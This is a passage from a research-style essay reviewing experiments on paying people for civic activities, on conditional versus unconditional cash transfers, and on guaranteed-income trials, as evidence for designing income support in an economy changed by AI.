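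In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) also studied payment for collecting charitable donations. On certain days each year, Israeli high-school students go door to door in pairs to collect money for causes such as cancer research. Before one of these days, the two economists spoke to six groups of 15 pairs. They told every group that the cause was important and that they would publish how much each pair collected. They offered two groups no payment, promised two groups 1% of what they collected, and promised the other two 10%.

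Unpaid pairs of teenagers collected an average of 239 shekels, compared with 154 for pairs paid a 1% commission and 219 for pairs paid 10%. The 1% commission came to about 1.5 shekels (40 US cents) per pair. Nine of the 30 pairs on 1% collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. Among pairs that collected at least 100 shekels, the commission made no significant difference, so it seems to have reduced donations mainly by discouraging some students from making an effort.

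The gap between the unpaid and 1% groups was large but only marginally significant (p = 0.098). Even that p-value overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent. Students normally collected with their classmates, so one unenthusiastic class could have lowered the 1% group's result.

A companion experiment found the same pattern. University students answered fewer questions on an intelligence test when they earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer than when they earned nothing extra (23.1 against 28.4 out of 50), and more when they earned a full shekel (34.7). *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) reports both experiments. Other people did not expect the drop. When 25 students could earn 5% of what a pair collected, 19 of them gave up a fifth of their share to be matched with a pair on the 1% commission. Officials who set a small payment may also wrongly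 expect it to increase effort.

Tiny payments do not always reduce effort. Online workers doing a dull typing task worked 24% harder for a piece rate of a fraction of a cent than for none. But they weren't working for a good cause, so they had less motivation to lose. The evidence for crowding out is better among charitable donors. Matthew Chao found that offering thank-you gifts lowered the share of people who gave to a nonprofit in a mail campaign, and found a similar effect online. FORRT's replication database entry *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* lists a successful replication of Chao's work in a 2024 project on online experiments.

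In Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's Swiss survey, the offer of compensation halved acceptance of a nuclear waste site. According to Frey and Jegen's *Motivation Crowding Theory* (2000), interviewers asked the same people twice in the spring of 1993 whether they would accept the site, adding the second time that parliament had decided to compensate every resident. The survey was therefore not a randomized trial of payment. The offer was 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs per person a year, when the median household in the survey earned 5,250 francs a month. The size of the offer made no significant difference.

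These were large sums, so the result does not fit the idea that only insultingly small payments backfire. But nobody answered the question twice without an offer of money, so some people may have changed their answer because a second question made them think harder about the waste, or because they disliked the idea that parliament had already decided.

A later German survey avoided this problem by assigning the offers at random. Simora's *The effect of financial compensation on the acceptance of power lines* analyzed about 10,000 answers to a question about building new lines. Offers of money for the community had no effect on acceptance, and offers to individual households lowered it. So the Swiss pattern held up in a better design, at least for what people say. Money for a household may look like a bribe, or like a sign that living near the line is unpleasant. Most Swiss people do not object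 to compensation in principle. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports that 71% of respondents in a 2023 survey approved of a reward for the region that hosts the repository, as long as it was not excessive.

### Paid volunteers

Some organizations pay their volunteers a little. In the 1990s, Frey and Goette's *Does Pay Motivate Volunteers?* used Swiss survey data to compare paid and unpaid volunteers. Receiving any payment was associated with about four fewer hours of volunteering. Among paid volunteers, larger payments were associated with more hours, but not enough to make up the difference at the typical payment. The charity collection showed a similar pattern. However, organizations chose whom to pay, which could produce the same numbers without any loss of motivation. A football club, for example, may pay a referee who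 turns up for one match but not a treasurer who works every weekend. In 2024, researchers who matched paid and unpaid volunteers at German sports clubs on their other characteristics found the opposite, that payment seemed to raise hours, recruitment and retention.

A randomized trial gives some support to the Swiss result. A team including the economists Rilke and Sliwka emailed 2,859 students to ask for help at an academic conference in 2012. Some emails just asked for volunteers or offered a certificate, while others offered an hourly wage of 1, 5 or 10 euros or mentioned that helpers would not have to pay the conference fee. Higher wages drew more applications and longer offers of work than lower ones. But none of the wages drew more applications than just asking for volunteers, and mentioning the waived fee drew fewer. Helping at a conference for a day or two is pleasant, sociable and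 good for a student's prospects, which may be why requests for unpaid help did so well.

The most recent evidence comes from long-term volunteers. German organizations can pay volunteers such as coaches and instructors a yearly allowance that is tax-free up to a limit, and many pay exactly that limit. In 2013 the government raised it from 2,100 to 2,400 euros. Tassi and Voorintholt (2026), in *The effects of monetary compensation on paid volunteers*, used a random 5% of German income tax returns to compare volunteers who had been paid the old limit, and so were likely to get a raise, with those who had been paid less. They found no significant change in how long the first group stayed in their positions relative to the second.

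Tassi and Voorintholt suggest that paid volunteers, like unpaid ones, probably care about the work itself or about their self-image. In their model, a person's satisfaction from volunteering depends on (1 − ρw)v, where v is the time volunteered, w is the yearly allowance and ρ is how much payment reduces that satisfaction. If ρ were 0.0001 per euro, for example, an allowance of 2,400 euros would make each hour feel 24% less worthwhile than an unpaid one. Raising the allowance increases volunteering when ρ is low, reduces it when ρ is high, and makes no difference at the one critical value where the price effect and crowding out cancel.

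An exact balance would be a coincidence. A simpler explanation is that the raise, at most 25 euros a month, was too small to matter. A coach who has trained the same team for six years is unlikely to stay or leave over that amount. The study also tests only an increase in a payment, not the introduction of one. Still, its results make it hard to argue that modest increases in allowances would keep volunteers from leaving, which was one of the German government's stated reasons for the reform.

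Payment may also matter more for some tasks than for others. A Dutch team asked people whether they would help their municipality integrate refugees, and found that small payments made no difference and large ones increased willingness only slightly. Fan and colleagues repeated the study in 2025. According to FORRT's *Financial Rewards Do Not Stimulate Coproduction*, modest payments made people more willing to help plan a public service, but larger ones had no further effect. People's willingness to help deliver the service barely changed. Both studies asked about intentions, which have been a poor predictor of behavior among blood donors.

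### Paying people to vote and fining them for staying home

The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos mailed registered voters in California offers of $2, $10 or $25 to vote in a local election, choosing at random who received which offer. The two smaller offers made little difference, but the $25 offer raised turnout by a few percentage points. La Raja and Schaffner (2022), in *A cash lottery increases voter turnout*, found in a field experiment that offering a lottery also raised turnout, and they contrast this with the modest effects of making voting easier or appealing to civic duty.

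Critics of paid voting worry that it would bring people to the polls who know nothing about the candidates. The political scientist Victoria Shineman tested this in San Francisco's 2011 municipal election. She surveyed 349 people before and after the election and offered some of them money to vote (The Monkey Cage, *Incentivizing participation would increase voter turnout and political information*, 2012). The people who received the offer voted at a higher rate and became better informed about politics. People who plan to vote have more reason to read the ballot guide. Her participants had agreed to answer surveys about politics, though, so they may have been more willing to read it than the average non-voter.

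Peru instead makes voting compulsory and fines people who abstain. In 2006 the government cut the fine by at least half, with the largest cuts in the poorest districts, but many voters did not know. León (2013), in *Turnout, Political Preferences and Information*, told a random group of them about the new fine, and they voted less than people who had not heard. He estimates that a 10% rise in the cost of voting lowers turnout by about 2%, counting a smaller fine as a higher cost because it makes abstaining cheaper. The people who stopped voting were less interested in politics, knew less about it and held more centrist views, but their policy preferences were much like those of the people who kept voting.

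The same reform had a much weaker effect across the country. A post on the research blog GlobalDev attributes this mostly to people not knowing about the new fines, which León's team had explained door to door in its experiment. *How Effective Are Monetary Incentives to Vote?* (Gonzales, León-Ciliotta and Martínez, 2022) compares the effect of the fine with that of the legal duty itself. Peruvians no longer have to vote once they turn 70, and turnout drops at that age. Removing the whole fine would lower turnout by less than a fifth of that drop. Most Peruvians therefore seem to vote because the law tells them to, and the size of the fine seems to matter little. A government that pays for activities might likewise influence people more by which activities it calls valuable than by how much it pays. That would be crowding in, although evidence about a legal obligation may not apply to a voluntary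 scheme.

Unconditional money may also increase voting, but much more slowly. Grant's *Universal Basic Income could be a powerful way to recognize and enable civic engagement* cites an American study of cash transfers to families. Children from the poorer half voted 10 to 20 percent more as adults if their families had received the money, but the transfers did not change how often their parents voted. Grant opposes making a basic income depend on voting or volunteering, because officials would have to pry into people's lives and any proof of engagement would be arbitrary. People who abstain as a political statement, for example, would lose their income.

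### Taxes and vaccination

Nadja Dwenger, Henrik Kleven, Imran Rasul and Johannes Rincke studied whether penalties destroy a sense of duty, using a small local tax that a Protestant church in Germany levied on its members. The church had never checked whether members paid what they owed. Most paid too little, but about a fifth paid at least the full amount even without penalties. The researchers randomly assigned members to receive different letters, some of which warned of a given chance of an audit.

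The warnings raised payments. If they had also crowded out the sense of duty, people who used to pay voluntarily should have started to pay less, perhaps only the minimum, but the researchers found no sign of this. The trial is one of the clearest tests of Frey's theory because it started from a record of purely voluntary payment. But it tested a threat rather than a reward, and a letter from one's own church may feel less controlling than one from a tax office.

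Vaccination against COVID-19 protects other people as well as the person vaccinated, and in 2021 many governments paid people to get it. In a Swedish trial of about 8,300 people, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group 200 kronor, about $24, to get their first dose within a month. According to official records, the offer raised the vaccination rate from 71.6% to about 75.8%. Several nudges without payment, such as asking people to think of others they would protect, had no clear effect.

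An additional vaccination was expensive, like an additional hour of volunteering in the earlier example, because nearly everyone who collected the 200 kronor would have been vaccinated anyway. Each one cost about $430 (24 × 75.8 / 4.2), which may still be cheap in a pandemic.

Payment worked less well among people who had decided against the vaccine. In Contra Costa County, California, researchers offered $10 or $50 to members of a public health plan who had remained unvaccinated for months after becoming eligible. The offers did not raise vaccination. The Swedish trial reached people while they were still deciding, and most of them were willing. The two trials suggest that a modest payment can lead undecided people to get vaccinated sooner but will not persuade people who oppose the vaccine.

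### Covering costs and paying rewards

A payment can also remove a barrier for people who already want to take part. A plumber who loses $250 of work to sit on a jury and receives $50 is still $200 worse off. Nobody would think she served for the money, and she is unlikely to think so herself, so the theories of crowding out give little reason to worry about such payments. They give more reason to worry when a payment exceeds what taking part costs.

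The same payment can compensate one person for lost earnings or expenses and reward another. For an unemployed person with no child care or travel to pay for, the $50 is income. If AI leaves many people without wages, fewer people will lose earnings by taking part in civic life, and payments that now compensate people will become rewards even if the amounts stay the same.

US federal courts pay jurors $50 a day, or $6.25 an hour for an eight-hour day, which is less than the federal minimum wage. Many state courts pay less. Jury service is compulsory, but judges excuse people for financial hardship and some people ignore the summons, so low pay affects who serves. When El Paso County in Texas raised its rate from $6 a day to $40, the share of people who answered a summons roughly doubled. Without a comparison county, it is unclear how much of that increase the higher pay caused.

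In 2022, San Francisco's courts tried a more targeted approach, offering $100 a day to jurors with low or moderate household incomes whose employers would not pay them during a trial. In a survey, about four in five participants said they could not have served without the money. People tend to say this about money they have just received, but the claim is plausible because a renter on low pay may not be able to miss two weeks of wages.

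Citizens' assemblies raise the same issue, but participation is voluntary. Organizers invite randomly chosen people to spend several weekends studying a question, such as climate policy, and recommend what the government should do. France's climate convention of 2019–20 paid its 150 members about 86 euros a day, the same as jurors, and added compensation for lost earnings and child care. Climate Assembly UK paid £150 a weekend. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 covered only expenses, and many members dropped out, though they may have had other reasons for leaving. Later Irish assemblies have paid members a modest sum.

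Few people accept invitations to citizens' assemblies, even with pay. Climate Assembly UK sent letters to about 30,000 households, and around 6% of them produced a volunteer. Organizers then choose members from the volunteers to match the population in age, sex, education and region. This can correct for a shortage of people without degrees, but less easily for a shortage of people who find politics dull. Pay should help with both because it gives people a reason to come if they don't already have one, which is an argument for offering a real reward and not just expenses.

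Paid service programs go further and pay people for months of full-time work. AmeriCorps, the main American program, gives full-time members a living allowance of around $20,000 and an education grant in return for about 1,700 hours of work in schools, parks and charities. An evaluation found that, years later, former members were more connected to their communities than people who had asked about the program but not joined. The sociologists Doug McAdam and Cynthia Brandt studied Teach For America, which places graduates in poor schools on ordinary teachers' salaries. They found that people who had completed the two-year program were less active in civic life afterward than those who had dropped out or turned down a place.

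Neither study assigned people to a program at random. The job may have worn out the former teachers, rather than the salary weakening their sense of duty. Both programs attract people who give up better-paid work to join, so the findings may not apply to people who enroll because they need the allowance.

### What US law allows

Voting is the one common civic act that the US government could not reward under current law. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 makes it a crime to pay, offer to pay or accept payment for registering or voting in an election with a federal candidate on the ballot, even if the payer doesn't ask for a vote for a particular candidate. The penalty is up to five years in prison.

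The law bans all payment for voting because the ballot is secret. A corrupt politician cannot check how someone voted, but he can check whether they voted, and he can limit his offers to neighborhoods where most people support him. A ban on buying votes for a candidate would not stop this, because he would never have to name one. Many people also object that payment would give the rich more influence over the poor, or that a vote should not have a price at all. These objections are weaker against a government that pays every voter the same amount, but the law makes no exception for such payments.

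Federal prosecutors interpret payment broadly, and it can include lottery chances and welfare benefits. An activity supplement for voting in a federal election would therefore be illegal, and so would counting the vote toward a participation income. In 2008 Starbucks offered free coffee to people who had voted, then extended the offer to everyone because of the law. In 2024 Elon Musk's political committee gave away $1 million a day to registered voters in swing states who signed a petition. The Justice Department warned that this might be illegal. A Pennsylvania judge let it continue, but he was ruling on state law.

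Free rides to the polls and paid leave to vote are legal because they make voting easier without rewarding it. The Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors thus distinguishes covering the cost of taking part from paying people to take part.

State rules apply when no federal office is on the ballot, and they vary. California's chief elections officer, Debra Bowen, said of one candidate's promotion that "it appears that it is not illegal under California law", but thought it probably should be. This is why researchers who wanted to pay voters used local elections in California, where fewer people vote than in a presidential election and those who do may differ from presidential voters.

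A government can lawfully pay for most other civic acts. Counties already pay poll workers, and the federal ban does not prevent a scheme from counting jury service, work on a citizens' assembly, volunteering or vaccination.

### Applying the four tests

People usually do at least as much of a civic act while they are offered payment as they would unpaid. The exceptions mostly involve tiny payments, offers to people who would enjoy helping anyway, and survey questions about accepting unwelcome facilities nearby. Income support would be much larger than most of these payments, but the Swiss survey suggests that a large sum can look like a bribe when a government asks people to accept something unpleasant. Study, care and volunteering are not like that, but some future approved activity might be.

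There is less evidence on what happens after payment ends, and most of it is reassuring. Shineman (2013) checked whether her San Francisco participants voted in the 2012 general election. The 2011 payment alone did not make the people it had brought to the polls more likely to vote again, and she does not describe any backlash. Turnout was higher among people she had also helped in ways that made it easier to vote and get information in the future. Payment alone may therefore raise turnout for only one election, while help with practical obstacles has a lasting effect.

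Florian Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues followed up the Swedish vaccine offer in 2023, using the national vaccination records and a survey. People who had been offered 200 kronor for the first dose were no less likely to get later doses without payment, and the researchers could rule out even small declines. This is the best test so far of whether payment damages a civic habit, partly because the records cover everyone, including people who ignored the offer. But the payment was a single small sum, and nobody had time to get used to it.

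Quality suffers when people can meet a requirement without serving its purpose. In Peru, a slightly larger fine raised turnout, but almost 90% of the additional votes were blank or invalid. Shineman's participants, by contrast, became better informed, perhaps because they were offered a reward rather than threatened with a penalty, or because they had chosen to join a study. Vaccination avoids this problem because a dose works as well in a reluctant person as in a willing one. Willingness matters most in work such as mentoring a child or sitting with someone who is dying, and none of these trials covers anything similar.

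Few studies have tested whether these payments affect other things that people do for free. The Swedish follow-up measured people's morals, trust and sense of civic responsibility and found no harm, and neither did a companion study in which Americans were told about their states' vaccine payments. In Germany, Tassi and Voorintholt found that volunteers who were likely to get the higher allowance neither gave more to charity nor, judging by their earnings, worked fewer paid hours. But voting or getting vaccinated takes only an hour or so. Atkinson's 35 hours of contribution a week would take up much of the time that people without jobs now give to relatives, neighbors and clubs, and these studies cannot show how much of that unpaid help would disappear.

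## What trials of cash with and without conditions found

People can easily ignore an offer of $24 for a vaccination, but income support may be most of what a person lives on, and anyone who fails the condition loses it. By 2009, more than 29 developing countries had conditional cash transfer programs, which pay poor families every month or so as long as they do something specific, usually keeping their children in school. Mexico's PROGRESA, the model for many of these programs, paid families about a fifth of what they normally spent.

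Researchers have tested these programs against unconditional cash. If some families receive money freely and others receive the same sum only when their children attend school, the difference between the groups is the effect of the condition. The same comparison matters for income support, since a government that supports people without wages will spend much of the money either way. A condition is worthwhile only if it leads people to do more of something useful than they would with unconditional cash, and if that gain outweighs the harm to those who fail to meet it.

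### Schoolgirls in Malawi

Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011), in *Cash or Condition?*, ran the first experiment designed to compare cash with and without conditions. The participants were 2,284 unmarried girls and young women, aged 13 to 22, who were in school in a poor district of southern Malawi. A lottery among small areas decided who was offered cash. In 46 areas, participants were offered cash if they attended school on at least 80% of days each month. In another 27, they were offered the same cash without conditions, and in 88 they were offered nothing.

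During the 2008 and 2009 school years, families received about $10 a month on average, nearly a tenth of what an average household consumed, shared between the girl and her parents. A girl in the conditional group who missed too much school lost the next month's payment, but she could earn later payments by going back. The table compares both groups with the girls who received no money.

| | Cash for attending school | Cash without conditions |
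|---|---|---|
| Terms in school, by girls' own reports | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Terms in school, by teachers' reports | Larger gain | 43% of that gain |
| Days attended in 2009, among girls in school | +8.0 points | No significant change |
| English reading test | +0.14σ | No significant change |
| Ever married (18.0% of girls without cash) | −1.2 points, not significant | −7.9 points |
| Ever pregnant (about 25% of girls without cash) | No significant change | −6.7 points |

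Teachers' reports showed that the condition more than doubled the effect of the money on schooling. The girls' own reports, which were less accurate, wrongly suggested that unconditional cash worked better. School attendance ledgers showed that 17% of the control girls who reported being enrolled in one term of 2009 had never come to school that term. Girls in the unconditional group exaggerated just as much, while girls in the conditional group, whose attendance the program checked every month, exaggerated about half as much.

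Unconditional cash delayed marriage and pregnancy far more than conditional cash did, almost entirely among girls who had left school. About half of the out-of-school girls in the conditional and control groups had married by early 2010, compared with roughly a quarter in the unconditional group. Girls who dropped out of the conditional program received nothing, so their families had the same reasons to marry them off early as families outside the program.

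The condition could delay marriage only by keeping girls in school. It reduced dropout by 5.8 percentage points, and girls out of school were about 50 percentage points more likely to be married, so the expected fall in marriage was about 3 points (0.058 × 0.5), which is too small for a trial of this size to detect.

In early 2010, just after the payments ended, 61% of the unconditional group and 69% of the conditional group were in school. From these rates, Baird and her co-authors roughly estimated that the condition kept 8 girls in every 100 in school who would have left with unconditional cash. Another 31 would have left either way, and under the condition they lost the money. The program therefore stopped paying almost four girls for each additional girl it kept in school.

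Those girls ended up no worse off than girls in the control group, who received no cash, but people who lost their wages and then failed a condition on their income support could end up much worse off.

The researchers also randomized the size of the payments. With a condition, $5 a month for the whole family kept girls in school as well as larger sums did. Without one, $5 had little effect on schooling, but each extra dollar a month for the parents added about 0.08 of a term and lowered the chance of marriage by 1.7 percentage points. A small conditional payment was therefore the cheaper way to increase schooling, but helping girls who left school required larger, unconditional payments. A government that wants to do both may need a separate payment for each.

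The unconditional group had only 283 girls, many of whom had friends in the conditional group and knew that someone checked those friends' attendance. One girl told an interviewer that the managers "cared for the conditional group only". Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that people will see checks as an attempt to control them, but this girl took them as a sign of interest in her friends' education. If others felt the same, the unconditional cash may have done less for schooling than it would have in a district without the other program.

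### Two years after the money stopped

In the first school term after the payments ended, girls who had received conditional cash were still more likely to be in school than the control group. If the payments had replaced their own wish to study, these girls should have been less likely to be in school than the control group.

The longer follow-up was more disappointing. *When the Money Runs Out* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2019) reports interviews from 2012, more than two years after the program. In the unconditional group, marriages and births had jumped as soon as the money stopped, and marriage and HIV infection rates were no longer lower than in the control group. These women also reported less control over their lives than women in the other two groups. There was some evidence that the children they had during the program were taller for their age, which would be a lasting benefit.

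Conditional cash had its lasting effects among a separate group of girls who had already left school when the program began. The program offered them cash only if they returned. About 61% reported going back, compared with 17% of similar girls who received no offer. Two years after the program ended, the girls offered cash had more education and had married and had children later, but they did not earn more.

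Among the girls who were in school at the start, 88% of the control group finished primary school without any cash. The conditional payments therefore went mostly to families whose daughters would have stayed in school for those years anyway, which left little room for the payments to increase schooling.

These later results matter less for income support that lasts decades than for a two-year program. Long-term support would be more like the period when Malawian families were still receiving money. During that period, unconditional cash protected girls, and conditional cash kept more of them in school.

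### A label instead of a condition

*Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in 320 rural school districts in Morocco. The government wanted to stop children from dropping out of primary school, and researchers helped it test whether cash payments to parents needed a condition. A lottery left 60 districts without the program. In the rest, parents received $8 to $13 a month for each child of primary school age, about 5% of an average household's spending.

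Some districts stopped a child's payment for any month with more than four absences. In the others, the money did not depend on attendance, but the government labeled it as support for education. Parents registered at the school with the headmaster, and posters described a program to fight dropout, with the phrase "So that your child's seat is not left empty". The lottery also decided whether mothers or fathers received the money, which made almost no difference.

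In the control districts, 10% of enrolled children dropped out within two years. Labeled payments to fathers cut the dropout rate by about three-quarters and nearly doubled the share of earlier dropouts who returned to school, from about 15% to 27%. The researchers confirmed these gains through unannounced visits to schools.

Children in districts where the money was conditional on attendance were about 2 percentage points less likely to be in school after two years than those in the labeled districts, and fewer earlier dropouts returned.

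Many parents didn't know whether payments depended on attendance. At the end of the first year, about half of the parents in both the conditional and unconditional districts thought they did, about what we would expect if parents were guessing. By the end of the second, only about 15% of parents in the conditional districts thought so, even though it was true there. Few children missed enough school to lose money, so few parents saw the rule enforced. The trial therefore shows that a condition few parents know about has little effect, but it doesn't show how parents would respond to one they understood.

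To receive the labeled cash, parents had to register each year at the school, where in practice headmasters also enrolled any child who was not yet a pupil. Cash sent by post without a label might have had a much smaller effect.

Benhassine and colleagues think the label worked by changing what parents believed. Parents in all the paid districts came to expect more from education and to think better of the local school, although the program had changed neither. They seem to have concluded that the government paid because school was valuable, whereas in Bénabou and Tirole's model an offer of payment can be bad news about the activity. Adults choosing their own courses may know more about them than these parents knew about schooling, and so would learn less from a label.

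### Reviews of many programs

Baird, Ferreira and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Effectiveness of Conditional and Unconditional Cash Transfers for Schooling Outcomes*, combined 35 studies from low- and middle-income countries. Cash raised enrollment with or without conditions but had at most a small effect on learning, though few studies measured it. The average effect on enrollment was larger with conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Programs that checked attendance and penalized absence had clearly larger effects than those that only announced a condition.

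*Unconditional cash transfers and child schooling* (2024) covers 38 studies of 22 programs in 18 countries and finds that cash without conditions raises enrollment and attendance. Enrollment rose more where wages were lower and among secondary school students. A research brief on African programs, *Impacts of Cash Transfers in Africa on Education*, finds no conclusive evidence that cash with attendance conditions works better than cash without conditions.

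These reviews and the Malawian trial conflict less than they seem to, because a condition can make a difference only when people would not have done the activity with unconditional cash. In Mexico, an administrative error led some PROGRESA families to receive the money without the condition. Their children were as likely as other PROGRESA children to attend primary school, but less likely to continue to secondary school, the stage at which many Mexican children dropped out. A trial in Burkina Faso found little difference overall between conditional and unconditional cash, but the researchers thought the condition helped girls and children who had been out of school.

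Attendance did not always lead to learning. Researchers writing on allAfrica later estimated that Morocco's program lowered scores on the end-of-primary-school exam by 0.12 standard deviations. Larger classes could explain this, or the program may have kept weaker students in school long enough to sit the exam.

Cash for schooling also works partly by letting poor families pay for uniforms or do without a child's wages. An unemployed adult in a rich country who receives enough to live on faces fewer such barriers, so unconditional cash might do less to increase study, and a condition might do more.

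### Motivation at an HIV clinic

The schooling trials measured what children did and give little evidence about whether payment changed how much anyone wanted to do it. In a trial in Tanzania, reported in *Do incentives undermine intrinsic motivation?*, Czaicki, Dow and colleagues (2018) asked patients directly. The patients were adults who had recently started HIV treatment and did not have enough to eat. The researchers randomly chose some to be offered cash worth about $11 a month and others food of the same value, for up to six months, if they kept their clinic appointments. A smaller comparison group received only the usual care and nutrition advice.

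The patients rated five reasons for taking their medicine, such as that it fitted their life goals, on a scale from 1 ("not at all true") to 3 ("very true"). The average rose from 2.79 at the start to 2.91 after six months and 2.95 after a year, six months after the payments ended. Motivation rose in every group, and the increases did not differ significantly between paid and unpaid patients.

This result counts against a large loss of motivation, but it can't rule out a modest one. Only 45 people in the comparison group answered the six-month survey. The estimates are consistent with the cash having reduced motivation by up to 0.11 points or increased it by up to 0.17, compared with no cash. A 0.11-point reduction is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the typical reduction in stated interest from rewards in Deci and colleagues' review of laboratory experiments. Patients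 also began near the top of the scale, so the survey could hardly have detected even much faster growth in one group's motivation. Patients took the surveys at the clinic, and some may have given the answers they thought the staff wanted.

Taking HIV medicine also mainly benefits the patient, and treatment makes people feel better, which may be why motivation grew in every group. Taking the medicine is more like quitting smoking than like volunteering or reading for pleasure. A payment that brings these patients to the clinic seems unlikely to undermine their reasons for staying in treatment.

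### Three years of $1,000 a month

To know what a condition could add, a government needs to know how people who receive unconditional cash spend their time.

The largest recent American trial gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports the results. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in Illinois or Texas when the trial started. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900, so the $1,000 payments raised them by about 40%. Participants recorded how they spent their time in a phone app on one weekday and one weekend day a month.

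Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and a little went to transportation and managing money. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small changes in time spent on child care, exercise, job search or self-improvement.

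Recipients were no more likely to earn a degree. Those in their twenties may have studied more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and older recipients studied slightly less if anything. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so didn't increase significantly. Their jobs didn't improve either, although the researchers asked about many aspects of them, from wages to canceled shifts. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but not in the second and third.

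These results give little support to the hope that unconditional cash will lead people to study and care for others. But averages can hide large changes among a few people. If 3.9% of recipients gave up jobs of 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, average work time would fall by 78 hours a year, or 1.5 hours a week, which is about the whole reduction. So the drop seems to come mainly from a few people who stopped working. If a quarter of them had started volunteering for 10 hours a week, average volunteering time across all recipients would have risen by only six minutes a week, which is almost certainly too little for the trial to detect.

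The trial also provides less evidence about people who lose their jobs, because most recipients kept working and gained little free time. Someone who loses a full-time job has 40 more hours a week to fill and may not want to spend them all on leisure.

OpenResearch's *Key Findings* from its own trial reports that the cash caused no significant change in recipients' voting, party loyalty, trust in institutions or support for democracy. In interviews, almost all recipients said the money had not changed their political participation. One had become more involved after making a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic, but people in both groups who had become more active tended to credit friends and other things unrelated to the cash.

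*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the academic paper on these results, tests whether poor people vote less because they lack money. If that were the main reason, an extra $1,000 a month should have raised recipients' turnout part of the way toward that of richer people. The researchers could rule out an effect as large as the turnout gap between income groups would predict. This fits the earlier finding in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* that cash transfers to families did not change how often the parents voted.

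### Other trials without conditions

In a Canadian trial in the 1970s, recipients seem to have put their time to more varied use. *Life after Work* (2019) analyzes the reasons people gave for not working while they had a guaranteed annual income. More of them said they were caring for someone or studying, and the increase was larger among women. More also said they simply did not want to work, and the biggest increase was in people who were unhappy with their job or its conditions. These reasons don't measure how people spent their time, so someone who named child care may already have been doing much of it. Canadian women in the 1970s also had fewer paid alternatives than American women today.

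Finland's trial is especially relevant because it removed conditions while keeping the payment about the same as the basic unemployment benefit. In 2017 and 2018, 2,000 unemployed people chosen by lottery received 560 euros a month. They did not have to look for a job, and they kept the money if they found one. In the second year they worked about six days more than the control group, so dropping the requirement did not stop people from working. Finland tightened the rules for other unemployed people in 2018, which makes it hard to say how much of the difference came from the trial.

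Finnish recipients were also more satisfied with their lives and more trusting of other people and institutions, but fewer than a third of them answered the survey, and an even smaller share of the control group did. In interviews, some recipients described doing more volunteering or caring for relatives, while others said little had changed. The interviews can't show how common each response was.

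In the German trial, where 1,200 euros a month left employment unchanged, the recipients were single people aged 21 to 40 with middle incomes, and none had to live on the payment alone. They were more likely than the control group to change jobs and to study. The trial had only about 120 recipients, so it could detect only large effects.

In 2026 reporters followed people in San Francisco Bay Area pilots that paid about $1,300 a month for a year, with funding from Google. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), one of the reporters, Eli Tan of The New York Times, described a recipient with a toddler. A few months into the program, she was attending community college while also supporting her mother and sister, who had lost their home and were sleeping on an air mattress and a couch. Tan also mentioned families who could afford a birthday party or a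 restaurant meal for once. These are a reporter's stories with no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the woman would have gone to college anyway. Her year would be hard to fit into a list of approved activities. Caring for her son and attending college would qualify under Atkinson's scheme, but housing her relatives might not.

### Well-being without paid work

Supporters of conditions often argue that people need something to do as well as money. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, covers evidence on this from people who already live without ordinary jobs, including unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and spouses who depend on a partner's income.

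Unemployment usually lowers people's life satisfaction and harms their health by more than the lost income can explain. Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. But retirees tend to be content if they chose to retire, and volunteering and other activities help protect their sense of purpose. Chan and colleagues conclude that a UBI is valuable but far from sufficient, and that societies should offer volunteering, civic roles, public employment or other substitutes for what jobs provide besides money.

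Their other main finding is that people fare much better without work when they chose to stop than when they had no choice. This makes it harder to justify requiring those substitutes, because a scheme that withholds a living income from anyone who does not volunteer takes away some of the choice that seems to make retirement pleasant. Volunteering appears to help retirees who took it up freely, though they may have been healthier and more sociable to begin with. This does not show that compulsory volunteering would help someone who had lost a job and did not want to volunteer.

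Income support could also affect well-being through status. Chan and colleagues note that unemployed people often become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. They seem to benefit from no longer being expected to have a job. A participation income might give recipients a similar status by treating care and study as contributions to society. An unconditional income for everyone could do the same if it made living without a job seem normal, but this might take a long time in a country where 67% of people think jobs are necessary for purpose and dignity.

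### A living income in return for study, care or volunteering

None of these trials gave adults a living income on condition that they study, care for someone or volunteer. The Malawian trial has the right design because it offered the same money with and without a condition, but the payments were less than a tenth of household consumption and went to schoolgirls and their parents. The Tanzanian patients were adults, but they earned $11 a month for going to a clinic. The American, Finnish and German trials paid larger sums but required no activity.

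In a three-year trial that ended in 2010, New York City paid poor families for children's attendance and checkups and for parents' full-time work and job training. The payments came to less than $3,000 a year per family, on top of any other income. During its economic crisis in 2002, Argentina began paying unemployed heads of households with children 150 pesos a month, usually in return for 20 hours a week of community work, training or school. The government did not choose recipients by lottery, so researchers could only compare them with similar people who had not joined. The Austrian job guarantee offered a full wage, but only to people who took a job.

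This gap matters because almost everyone would take part if their living depended on it, so any crowding out would be hard to see in attendance records. Researchers would have to use the other three tests to look for it, and most of the small-payment trials applied only some of them.

A trial to fill this gap would offer every participant the same income but require a randomly chosen group to do an activity to receive it. A third group could get a guaranteed income plus a supplement for doing the activity. The researchers would need to observe what participants did or check with the organizations they helped. If the Malawian team had relied on the girls' reports, it would have concluded that unconditional cash kept more of them in school than conditional cash did.

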